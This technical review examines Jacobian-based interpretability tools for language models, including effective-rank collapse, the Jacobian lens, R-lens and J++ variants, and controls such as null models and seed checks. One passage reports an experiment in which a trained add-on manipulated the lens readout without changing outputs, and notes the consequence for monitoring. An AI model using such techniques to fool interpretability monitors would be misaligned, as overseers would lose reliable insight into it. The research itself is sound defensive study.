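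The paper also averages each layer's Jacobian over the samples and computes the eigenvalues of each average. About 98% come in complex pairs, each corresponding to a plane that the layer both rotates and scales. The paper presents this as evidence that transformers route information through rotations. But the percentage is about what chance would produce, since a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with independent Gaussian entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which makes almost 99% of its eigenvalues complex.

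The layers became more symmetric with depth, meaning that their leading input and output directions overlapped more. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.016 is chance. Most of the rise came from the skip connection. The overlap for $R_\ell$ alone stayed below about 0.20, and the size of $R_\ell$ relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 through the model, in line with Everett's account of Pre-Norm.

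The main result is the effective rank of the product of the layers' linear maps, which Fernando and Guitchounts measured as the exponentiated entropy of the squared singular values. In Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. It was 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers and about 42 for OLMo's 32.

This kind of collapse can happen without any change in the eigenvalues. Suppose a layer reads the component of the stream along a unit vector $a$ and adds 0.3 times that amount along a perpendicular unit vector $b$. Its Jacobian is $I + 0.3\,b a^\top$. All its eigenvalues are 1, and its singular values in the plane of $a$ and $b$ are 1.16 and 0.86. Because $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, $ba^\top ba^\top = 0$, so the Jacobian of thirty such layers in sequence is $I + 9\,ba^\top$. Its eigenvalues are still 1, but its singular values in that plane are 9.1 and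 0.11, which gives a condition number of 83.

Matrices like this are called non-normal. Their eigenvectors aren't perpendicular, so their singular values differ from the magnitudes of their eigenvalues. The Schur decomposition, $J_\ell = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$, separates the eigenvalues, held in $\Lambda$, from the non-normal part $N$, which has entries only above the diagonal. $Q$ is a change of perpendicular axes. Fernando and Guitchounts altered $N$ or $Q$ in every layer's average Jacobian while keeping $\Lambda$ fixed, then multiplied the Jacobians together again.

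| Effective rank of the product | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained layers | 7.1 | 55.5 |
| $N$ removed | 45.4 | 314 |
| $N$ replaced by random numbers of the same total size | 216 | 349 |
| Axes $Q$ replaced by random ones | 16.5 | 305 |

In the third row, random changes of the same size don't produce the collapse, so the collapse depends on the arrangement of the trained layers as well as their strength.

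Two studies of that arrangement have compatible results because they compared different pairs of directions. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions one layer writes most strongly overlap with those the next layer reads most strongly at close to the chance level. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied the updates $R_\ell$ in more than 30 language models and found that their top singular vectors were aligned across depth. They compared input directions with input directions and output directions with output directions. The thirty-layer example satisfies both findings because every layer reads $a$ and writes $b$, and no layer reads what another one wrote. Repeated updates of this kind could plausibly cause much of the collapse in trained models, though neither paper tests that directly.

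### Whether training causes the collapse

OLMo's developers published its initial random weights, so Fernando and Guitchounts could repeat the measurement on the untrained model. The full product had an effective rank of about 326 before training and 42 after, roughly an eightfold drop. The paper's statement that the trained value is two orders of magnitude below initialisation compares it with 4,006, the value for the last untrained layer alone. The calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values of each product, which limits how high the untrained figure could be, so the real drop may well be larger than eightfold.

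The collapse in OLMo therefore seems to be mostly learned. Aubry and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the alignment they found was absent in untrained models and grew as two Pythia models trained. Architecture still contributes, since Everett's random networks also lose rank. Fernando and Guitchounts had no untrained versions of Llama or Gemma, the models with the lowest trained ranks, for comparison.

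The layer Jacobians also have a problem. Fernando and Guitchounts computed them by passing each activation through an isolated copy of its layer with no other tokens present, so every attention head had to put all its weight on that one token. In the original text, a head might have put a tenth of its weight there and the rest on earlier tokens, and a change in the activation could also have shifted those weights. The Jacobians are therefore exact derivatives of a computation that the model doesn't perform on ordinary text.

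Ostrow and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating through the whole second half of four models on real prompts. They computed 768 Jacobians per model and fitted power laws to the singular values. But these Jacobians describe how a change at one token position affects the next position. Only attention can carry a change between positions, so these matrices have no identity term, and their singular values should decay somewhat even without a learned bottleneck.

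As with the fitted maps in *CAST*, a low effective rank can come from a few very large gains rather than from lost directions. Fernando and Guitchounts write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the output, and that this bottleneck limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry. But showing that information is lost would require comparing the small singular values with the size of the differences that later layers can still use.

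## The averaged Jacobian and the low-rank early layers of the Jacobian lens

A Jacobian computed in one context describes only how the model responds in that context. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many contexts, which preserves the responses they share and tends to cancel the rest. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens vectors occupy a small part of the residual stream and the lens returns mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture what they contain.

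### How the lens works

For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \underset{t' \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer activation at position $t'$. The average runs over the position $t$ of a small change, every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. Each sequence has 8,256 such pairs of positions, so the average covers more than eight million Jacobians.

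Computing the Jacobian for each pair of positions separately would be very slow, so the program sums one coordinate of the final activation over all 128 positions and backpropagates from the sum. A change at position $t$ can't affect earlier positions, so the gradient at $t$ is the sum of that change's effects on the coordinate at $t$ and all later positions. Averaging these gradients over $t$ and over sequences gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer at once. The full matrix takes one backward pass per coordinate, or thousands per sequence in a large model. Summing over the final activation's positions $t'$ instead of averaging changes $J_\ell$ only by a constant factor, which the readout removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

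The readout is

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. Up to that rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of $h_\ell$ with the token's lens vector, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

The skip connection contributes an identity matrix only when $t' = t$, which is true of 128 of the 8,256 pairs. In the other 98%, the change has to pass through attention, and each effect is smaller. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured these effects in six open models and found that at most a quarter of a change's immediate effect reaches even the next token, falling to 3–6% in the deepest layers. (Elie says an AI model ran these experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the article.) The identity therefore dominates $J_\ell$ in late layers, but in early layers,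 over a hundred small effects on later tokens can add up to more than the effect on the token itself.

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so an activation has many decompositions into lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues look for one that uses few of them, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. They use gradient pursuit, which picks lens vectors one at a time and adjusts the coefficients as it goes. The J-space is the set of all points that such combinations can produce. It isn't a subspace. For example, if a plane had three lens vectors 120° apart and each combination could use only one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin.

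In the middle layers, a typical activation has about 25 lens vectors active above chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

### A small subspace that is also full-rank

Gurnee and colleagues measure how far the lens vectors spread by counting the directions needed to capture a given share of their variance (the variance-threshold count) and dividing by the maximum, which is the width of the model. With layers renumbered from 0 to 100, the fraction is small in the early layers and rises sharply around layer 38, after which the lens vectors span most of the stream. It rises again near the output, where $J_\ell$ approaches the identity.

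Yet the same paper remarks that the lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, and that the matrix they form is full-rank. This can be consistent with low-rank early layers, because "full-rank" here refers to algebraic rank. Suppose a lens for a model of width 1,000 has ten singular values of 100 and 990 of 1. Its algebraic rank is 1,000, but ten directions account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Counting only the singular values above 5% of the largest would also give ten. Almost any matrix has full algebraic rank after rounding, so we can learn little about the early layers from it.

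A lens with few strong directions returns similar words for very different activations. In the extreme case, $J_\ell \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, so $J_\ell h$ is always a multiple of $u_1$. Normalisation removes its length and only its sign can vary, so the lens can return only two rankings of the vocabulary, one the reverse of the other. With ten strong directions, every readout is a mixture of the same ten token lists. Such a lens would produce noise even if the activations contained many readable concepts.

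The low dimension may also explain why the number of active lens vectors is near zero in the first third of the layers. If the lens vectors lie mostly in a small subspace, they can reconstruct only the part of an activation inside it, and they may do no better than random directions for that reason alone. The near-zero count is therefore not independent evidence that the layers are empty.

### What averaging does to singular values

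Low rank in an average doesn't imply low rank in the matrices that went into it. Take two contexts with the Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has full rank and a condition number of 1. Their mean has a single nonzero entry, the 1 at the top left, so its rank is one. The second coordinate affects the output as strongly as the first in both contexts, but its effects have opposite signs in the two contexts and cancel in the mean.

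Averaging can also hide low rank. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

each have a condition number of 100, but their mean is 0.505 times the identity, which is perfectly conditioned. A different direction is weak in each context, and the mean suggests that none is.

Ostrow and colleagues give a larger version of the second example. All the matrices have the same exponentially decaying singular values, $e^{-\beta}, e^{-2\beta}, \dots, e^{-\beta d}$, and the same two sets of singular directions, but each matrix assigns the values to the directions in a random order. Averaging many such matrices gives every direction nearly the same gain. With 100 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$, each matrix has a condition number of about 20,000, while the mean of a thousand matrices has a condition number of about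 1.4.

They also compared their individual Jacobians for the second halves of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B with each model's mean Jacobian, using text that ranged from Swahili Wikipedia to recipes and SQL. When they plotted the 100 leading singular values in two dimensions, the mean did not look like a typical individual Jacobian. The space spanned by its leading singular vectors was also atypical. So the spectrum of $J_\ell$ shouldn't be read as the spectrum of the model's response to a typical prompt.

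### Magnitude and coherence

To describe what survives averaging, Ostrow and colleagues split the lens's response to a direction into three factors. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between tokens (a lag), and let $v$ be a unit vector. Then

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of $Kv$ over all contexts and lags. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging $Kv$ over lags within each context, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remaining length that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The largest singular value of the lens is the maximum of $a\rho_\tau\rho_c$ over all directions $v$, and each later singular value is the maximum over directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier maxima.

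In the two-dimensional examples there is only one lag, so $\rho_\tau = 1$, and the other factors are:

| Pair of Jacobians | Direction | Magnitude | Context coherence | Gain in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs in the second entry | First axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite signs in the second entry | Second axis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak direction changes | Either axis | 0.505 | 1 | 0.505 |

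The factorisation holds by definition for any set of matrices, but measuring its factors separately is still informative. If magnitude collapses in most directions, the model responds to few of them, whereas if coherence collapses, the model responds to many directions but differently in each context.

Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors at the middle layer of each of the four models. They fitted each lens on 512 Wikipedia articles and tested its 50 leading directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three declined steadily from the first direction to the last, and the lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. The principal components of the activations also had large magnitudes, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens from the sixth direction on. Repeating these measurements in the first third of the layers would show whether magnitude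 or coherence falls there.

The theory also includes a model in which contexts share some response directions and each has private ones. If the private responses of two contexts overlap little, averaging shrinks them relative to the shared ones. If the gaps between singular values are also large enough, Wedin's theorem guarantees that the lens's leading directions stay close to the shared directions.

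A direction's singular value in the lens doesn't determine how much of the activations' variance it explains. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example that has two directions. The gain along the first is constant, while the gain along the second changes sign between contexts and between neighbouring positions, so the lens keeps only the first. The activations can have any variance along each direction. If the variances are 0.01 and 1, the lens direction explains 1% of the total, and swapping them raises its share to 99% without changing any Jacobian. The theory is therefore compatible with the low variance of the J-space, but it would also have been compatible with a high variance.

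The best test of the theory comes from small transformers trained on an artificial task. Three hidden states each move around a ring, and the tokens reveal them only some of the time, so the model has to keep track of them. Ostrow and colleagues could work out how the optimal predictor would respond, and varied one factor at a time:

| Factor varied | How | Did the lens rank the hidden states as predicted? |
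|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Some states persist for longer | Yes, in every training run |
| Lag coherence | Some states rotate faster | Yes, except in one run at the second layer |
| Context coherence | Another variable sometimes inverts what a token reveals | Yes, but with more noise |

In the last case, the transformers treated the least coherent state much more consistently than the optimal predictor would. Some lens directions also matched other variables, such as whether the current token was informative.

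Because the lens favours lag-coherent directions, it picks up slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, more strongly than information that changes with every word. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that instead weight each lag by a rotating factor, $e^{-i\omega\tau}$. In the artificial task, changing $\omega$ brought out the states that rotated at the matching speed.

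### Whether the average is a regression

The lens also has a statistical interpretation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the later activations as a function $f$ of one earlier activation $h$ with probability density $p$. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_i(h)\,\frac{\partial \log p(h)}{\partial h_j}\right].$$

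If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $-C^{-1}(h-\mu)$. The average Jacobian then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,C^{-1},$$

which is exactly the least-squares map from the earlier activation to the later ones. This is Stein's lemma. On this reading, the lens computes a regression without inverting a covariance matrix.

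Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, because they contain outlier dimensions and massive activations. The averaged Jacobian and the least-squares map can then differ greatly. Suppose a coordinate is ±0.1 at 99% of tokens and ±100 at the rest, and the later layers clip it to between −1 and 1. The average slope is 0.99, because the slope is 1 at 99% of tokens and 0 at the rest. The least-squares slope is about 0.01, because the rare large values dominate the fit. Yan and colleagues include an exact term for the non-Gaussian part of the difference, so they don't claim that the two maps are equal in practice.

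A second difference between the averaged Jacobian and a regression would remain even if every activation were Gaussian, because a regression, unlike a derivative, doesn't hold the rest of the context fixed. Suppose a later activation is the sum of the activations at two positions. Its derivative with respect to either one is 1. But if the two have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, regressing the sum on one of them gives a slope of 1.5, because that activation also helps predict the other.

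These gaps may be why the lens is useful. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues that regression captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute, while a Jacobian captures only what a slight increase in the concept would lead the model to say. This explanation for the lens's advantage would fail if the lens were simply a regression. In the comparisons by Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens often skipped the intermediate steps and showed the final answer. When the model was asked for the colour of the fourth planet, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color" and "Mars" first. The tuned lens learns from correlations between activations and outputs, though it does not fit activations by least squares.

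On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the nonlinear and non-Gaussian errors both shrink as the starting layer gets closer to the target. They conclude that large errors explain why the lens fails in early layers. This fits the idea of a degenerate lens, but their total error adds a squared error in activations to a squared difference in slopes, which have different units. Also, the distance from the least-squares map measures the lens's failure only if that map would give better readouts, and the tuned lens makes that doubtful.

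### Directions that activations never take

Stein's lemma also assumes that activations can occur anywhere in the residual stream. If they lie on a thin surface, part of each Jacobian describes how the output would respond if the activation moved off that surface. Suppose the second coordinate of an activation, $x_2$, is always 0 and the output is $x_1 + c\,x_2$. The Jacobian is $(1, c)$, but $c$ never affects the output.

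Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, split each Jacobian into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They prove that, under mild conditions, a smooth function can change the perpendicular part of the average almost arbitrarily without changing the outputs on real activations. To test whether actual weights could do this, they trained a small add-on to one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, using the sentence "time flies like an arrow, fruit flies like a banana". The lens then ranked "toaster" first and "banana" 83rd, although the model's most likely continuation stayed the same and its probabilities barely changed. The test was a deliberate attack on a single sentence, but it matters for anyone who wants to use the lens as a monitor.

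When Mackey and colleagues kept only the part along the surface in three models, the lens became substantially worse, so much of its normal readout comes from the part at right angles to the surface. The directions along the surface vary between contexts, and their contributions cancel more with depth through the middle and late layers, so this cancellation doesn't explain why the lens has so few directions in the early layers. The right-angled part isn't arbitrary in an ordinary model, since training shapes it too. It also describes how the model responds when steering pushes activations off the surface.

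### Evidence on the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues do not decide between two explanations for the lens's low-rank early layers. The lens may be degenerate there, because the average Jacobian relates them to a final layer many steps away. Or the early layers may contain no verbalizable information that is both linearly accessible and causally relevant, because such information takes several layers to compute.

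They tested, without using the lens, whether the model itself changes at layer 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. They measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed names. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly along this line as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near one end until the mixture reached a certain ratio, then switched abruptly to the other.

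Something in the model changes at about the depth where the lens begins to work. This doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty, and the lens readouts from the same experiment suggest they aren't. In the very first layers, neither country ranked highly, even when the input was unmixed. The country's name must be in the stream there, because the first activation encodes little besides the current token, so the lens seems to miss it. A few layers later, still before layer 38, the lens did pick up unmixed names.

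The tuned lens offers some evidence for the other explanation. In roughly the first third of the model, its trained matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from an offset that is the same for every input. Apparently, training learned nothing from these activations that helped to predict the next token. However, it may have failed to learn a relationship that was there. In Whipp's experiments on GPT-2, gradient descent failed to learn most of a nearly linear relationship because the inputs were badly conditioned. A concept can also be present in the activations without helping to predict the very next token.

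A few extreme Jacobians could also make the average look low-dimensional. Suppose that, in 100 dimensions, 999 prompts have the identity as their Jacobian, and one prompt has the identity plus a map from one direction to an orthogonal one with a gain of 40,000. The mean is the identity plus the same map with a gain of 40. One direction then accounts for 94% of the sum of squared singular values, even though 999 of the 1,000 Jacobians treat every direction equally.

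Gurnee and colleagues report that individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of estimator to matter. They tried replacing the mean with the median of each entry across prompts, which would remove the outlier in this example, and the lens performed about as well. They also found that ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and that going up to 1,000 brought modest improvements. These results are reassuring for the lens as a whole, but they can't show whether the median or more prompts would repair the early layers. The readout test counts a concept as found if it appears at any layer, so a lens could score well from its middle layers alone.

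Yan and colleagues found a similar concentration across positions. A small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. These are mainly pairs of nearby tokens and pairs that include one of a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. But the concentration increases with depth, and the lens works best in the later layers, so concentration alone can't explain why it works poorly in the early layers.

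Replications on open models make a coding mistake or an unlucky sample an unlikely explanation for the low-rank early layers. The Jacobians in *JLence*, a from-scratch reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, agreed with finite differences to within about 1–2%. Elie found a distinct block of early layers in open models too. Two lenses fitted separately to the same model had a centered kernel alignment of about 0.997, compared with 0.5–0.7 for lenses from different models. In the middle layers, the lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens had a participation ratio of 200 to 600, so even there the lens has far fewer effective directions than tokens. Elie warns that the lens changes with the text used to fit it. The close agreement between fits shows that sampling noise is small, but it doesn't rule out a distortion caused by averaging, which would recur in every fit.

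The lens may also work poorly in small models. *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. In the first two layers, the correct answer's average rank was worse than 11,000th. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 made essentially no difference. The lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at this than the other two lenses. But on GPT-2 it did worse on a second task too, even though that task should have favoured it.

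### Changing the backward pass

The strongest evidence that the early layers contain readable concepts comes from a modified lens. *R-lens* keeps the averaging and the readout but replaces the derivative with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. There are three changes:

- The denominator in each normalisation step counts as a constant.
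- The activation function $z\,s(z)$, where $s$ is the logistic function, counts as $z$ times a constant.
- Where the MLP multiplies two quantities, each receives half of its ordinary gradient.

The first two resemble Golden's detached Jacobian, but the third differs. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, Golden's method freezes one factor, while the R-lens halves the gradient from $(3, 2)$ to $(1.5, 1)$. Both methods reproduce the output of 6, but the R-lens treats the factors alike. Attention keeps its ordinary derivative.

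These rules may help because they make contexts more consistent. The activation function's true slope is −0.09 at $z = -2$ and 0.93 at $z = 1$, and contributions with opposite signs partly cancel in an average. The R-lens replaces these slopes with 0.12 and 0.73, and its values are never negative. Comparing the context coherence of the two lenses would test this explanation.

The R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4 on the word "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, while the ordinary lens shows it at layer 20. On "sushi", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the ordinary lens at layer 14. The ordinary lens sometimes misses the concept completely, as with "Verona", where it ranks "Italy" below 1,000th while the R-lens ranks it first around layer 5. The improvement grew with model size, from none in the smallest models to its largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion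 parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of matched lenses, notes that both lenses in a pair use the same forward pass, so any difference between them comes from the gradients.

*R-lens* concludes that early layers clearly do contain something to read. That seems right for the concepts in its examples. A concept that can be read from layer 4 with one linear map was available there, even though the ordinary lens failed to show it.

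Whether the model uses these early concepts is less certain. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the ordinary lens's direction did, in nearly all the models. One version of the test removed the directions from only the first half of the layers, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ordinary lens starts to work before the end of that half. Removing them from the first third alone would be a better test. The R-lens is also no longer the derivative of the model's output, so its readout can show that a concept is present but isn't enough to predict the effect of a small change to the activation.

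The early layers could still differ from the middle ones. "Italy" may be available at "Verona" only because the model has retrieved a fact about the word, which is simpler than computing an answer and holding it for later use. In Qwen3.6-27B, centered kernel alignment grouped the layers into two or three blocks with the R-lens and four or five with the ordinary lens, so some of the boundaries between blocks, but not all, seem to depend on the lens.

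Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a further revision, the J++ lens. They attribute part of the problem to source positions whose gradients are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these with learned weights, which mostly remove the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. It still has one matrix per layer, and it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

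This supports the view that averaging causes some of the damage. Because the J++ lens combines several changes, its overall score doesn't show how much each one helps, and filtering tokens can improve a readout without improving the matrix. Findings also differ on which positions to keep. Yan and colleagues improved the lens by using only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians, which are the most likely to be outliers. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, as well as positions followed by punctuation, and saw no meaningful improvement. Size alone may be a poor guide, since a large Jacobian can come from a position that many later tokens depend on or from one where the gradient is unstable. Comparing the singular values of the ordinary lens and the R-lens at the same early layer would show whether the R-lens's better readouts come with more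 directions or with few but more useful ones.

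## Tests that separate a feature from an artifact

Close agreement between separately fitted Jacobian lenses rules out sampling noise, but not distortion from averaging. The other tests also rule out some artifacts but not others. It makes sense to start with the tests that need little compute and save interventions on the network for findings that pass them.

### Higher precision

Repeating an analysis in float64 usually takes minutes and helps show which singular values come from rounding error. Rounding error shrinks in proportion to the unit roundoff, which is about 500 million times smaller in float64 than in float32, while singular values that come from the network hardly change. For the value-output product of a head in the smallest GPT-2, the 704 false singular values drop from roughly $10^{-7}$ of the largest to roughly $10^{-16}$, and the 64 real ones stay where they were.

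The test only works on numbers that haven't already been rounded. It also misses any artifact that would appear even in exact arithmetic, such as a covariance matrix having only 49 nonzero eigenvalues because it was computed from fifty activations.

### Refitting on split data

The next test fits the matrix separately on two halves of the data. The data should be split by document, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as independent.

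Comparing the two lists of singular values isn't enough, since pure noise gives nearly the same list twice. A better check takes the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ from the first half's matrix $A_1$ and computes $u^\top A_2 v$ with the matrix from the second half. Suppose both halves contain independent square noise of width 768, scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to 2:

| Strength of the shared signal | Top singular value, first half | Average of $u^\top A_2 v$, second half |
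|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.83 |

The second-half figure has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a signal of strength 1.1 is obvious on the second half, even though the singular value barely exceeds the noise.

Splitting the data doesn't detect artifacts that affect both halves equally. A ridge penalty shrinks the same directions in each half, massive activations dominate both, and the false waves that principal component analysis finds in smooth data appear in both.

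If a tool's training starts from random weights, the test also needs to vary the seed. The main example is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary. Most directions get a coefficient of zero, either because training penalizes the coefficients' total size (L1) or because the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest (TopK).

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features varied with the seed in three language models and on two datasets. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives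 a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Comparing subspaces instead of vectors

Two fits can differ in every vector and still span the same space. Suppose the model represents something as a plane, and one autoencoder has features at 0° and 90° in that plane while another has features at 45° and 135°. The best match between their features has a cosine of 0.71, which is below most cutoffs, even though both pairs span the same plane.

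*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each autoencoder feature would reappear when training is repeated with a new seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model where the true features were low-dimensional subspaces, autoencoders recovered the subspaces but split them into different directions each time. Instability is therefore a reason to distrust a feature's exact direction, but it doesn't prove that the feature is noise.

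To compare two $k$-dimensional subspaces, put perpendicular unit vectors for each into the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ and compute

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_1^\top U_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones. In 768 dimensions, the random average is 0.026 for $k = 20$ and 0.52 for $k = 400$, so an overlap of 0.5 is strong evidence when $k = 20$ but no evidence when $k = 400$. Choosing a $k$ that separates two nearly equal singular values makes a stable structure look unstable.

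### Null models and random networks

A reproducible subspace can still come from the text or the architecture rather than from training. A null model tests for this by removing only the structure in question and keeping as much of the original set-up as possible.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with ones trained on several random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. In the others, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and either replaced the embeddings too or kept them. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random embedding each time a token appeared.

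Their main metric was how well a language model could explain the autoencoder's features. For 100 features per autoencoder, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 read passages that activated the feature and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. On reconstruction metrics such as explained variance, trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than to the control.

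A random network can score well on interpretability because its activations still carry the identity of the input token. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then any matrix $W$ maps it to $(WD)z$, which is an equally sparse combination of new directions. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches or running shoes. This feature is easy to explain correctly, but the network didn't have to learn anything to produce it.

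Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones with a different measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. This entropy rose with depth in trained models, so later features responded to a wider range of tokens, but it stayed low in random networks. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and were also easy to explain.

Two earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. One found that explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and the other found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The first result fits the gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. They argue that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare. They claim only that a high average score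 isn't evidence that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead randomises parts of the autoencoder and leaves the network unchanged. One baseline fixes the dictionary directions at random values, another lets each direction move only a limited angle from its random start, and a third fixes the encoder, which computes the coefficients. A random dictionary tests whether a score depends on what the autoencoder learned. A feature could pass this test but fail the one with a random network, which checks whether the score depends on what the model learned, or vice versa.

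### Controls for the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses several null models, each aimed at a different alternative explanation.

The simplest test is a comparison with random directions. A program that can choose 25 vectors from a dictionary of many thousands will reconstruct part of any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues report only what the lens vectors explain beyond an equally large random set. They also measured how strongly the next MLP responded to unit vectors, and in the middle layers it responded about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random ones.

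Random directions are a weak control because activations concentrate in a few dimensions. Ostrow and colleagues found that even the activations' principal components have larger effects than random directions. A stricter control draws each random vector as $C^{1/2}g$, where $C$ is the activation covariance and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise, so the random vectors vary most in the same directions as the activations. Gurnee and colleagues used a covariance-matched baseline when they asked which autoencoder features the lens maps to a few specific words.

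The rotated control applies one random rotation $R$ to all the lens vectors. If $V$ has these vectors as columns, then $(RV)^\top(RV) = V^\top V$, so the rotated set has the same singular values and the same angles between its members. Only its orientation relative to the network changes. The control helps test the claim that certain attention heads specialise in copying lens vectors between token positions, because a set with few effective dimensions might be easy for some head to copy whatever its orientation.

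Finally, damaging a network often impairs it regardless of which directions are involved. Norm-matched ablations control for this by changing the activation by the same amount along other directions.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any large set of vectors would do | MLP response about 10 for lens vectors, 1 for random ones |
| Covariance-matched directions | Lying where activations vary most is enough | Most features had diffuse readouts, but a long tail had sharp ones |
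| Rotated lens vectors | The set's spectrum and internal angles are enough | The best heads for the real vectors copied them more strongly and faithfully than the best heads for the rotated ones |
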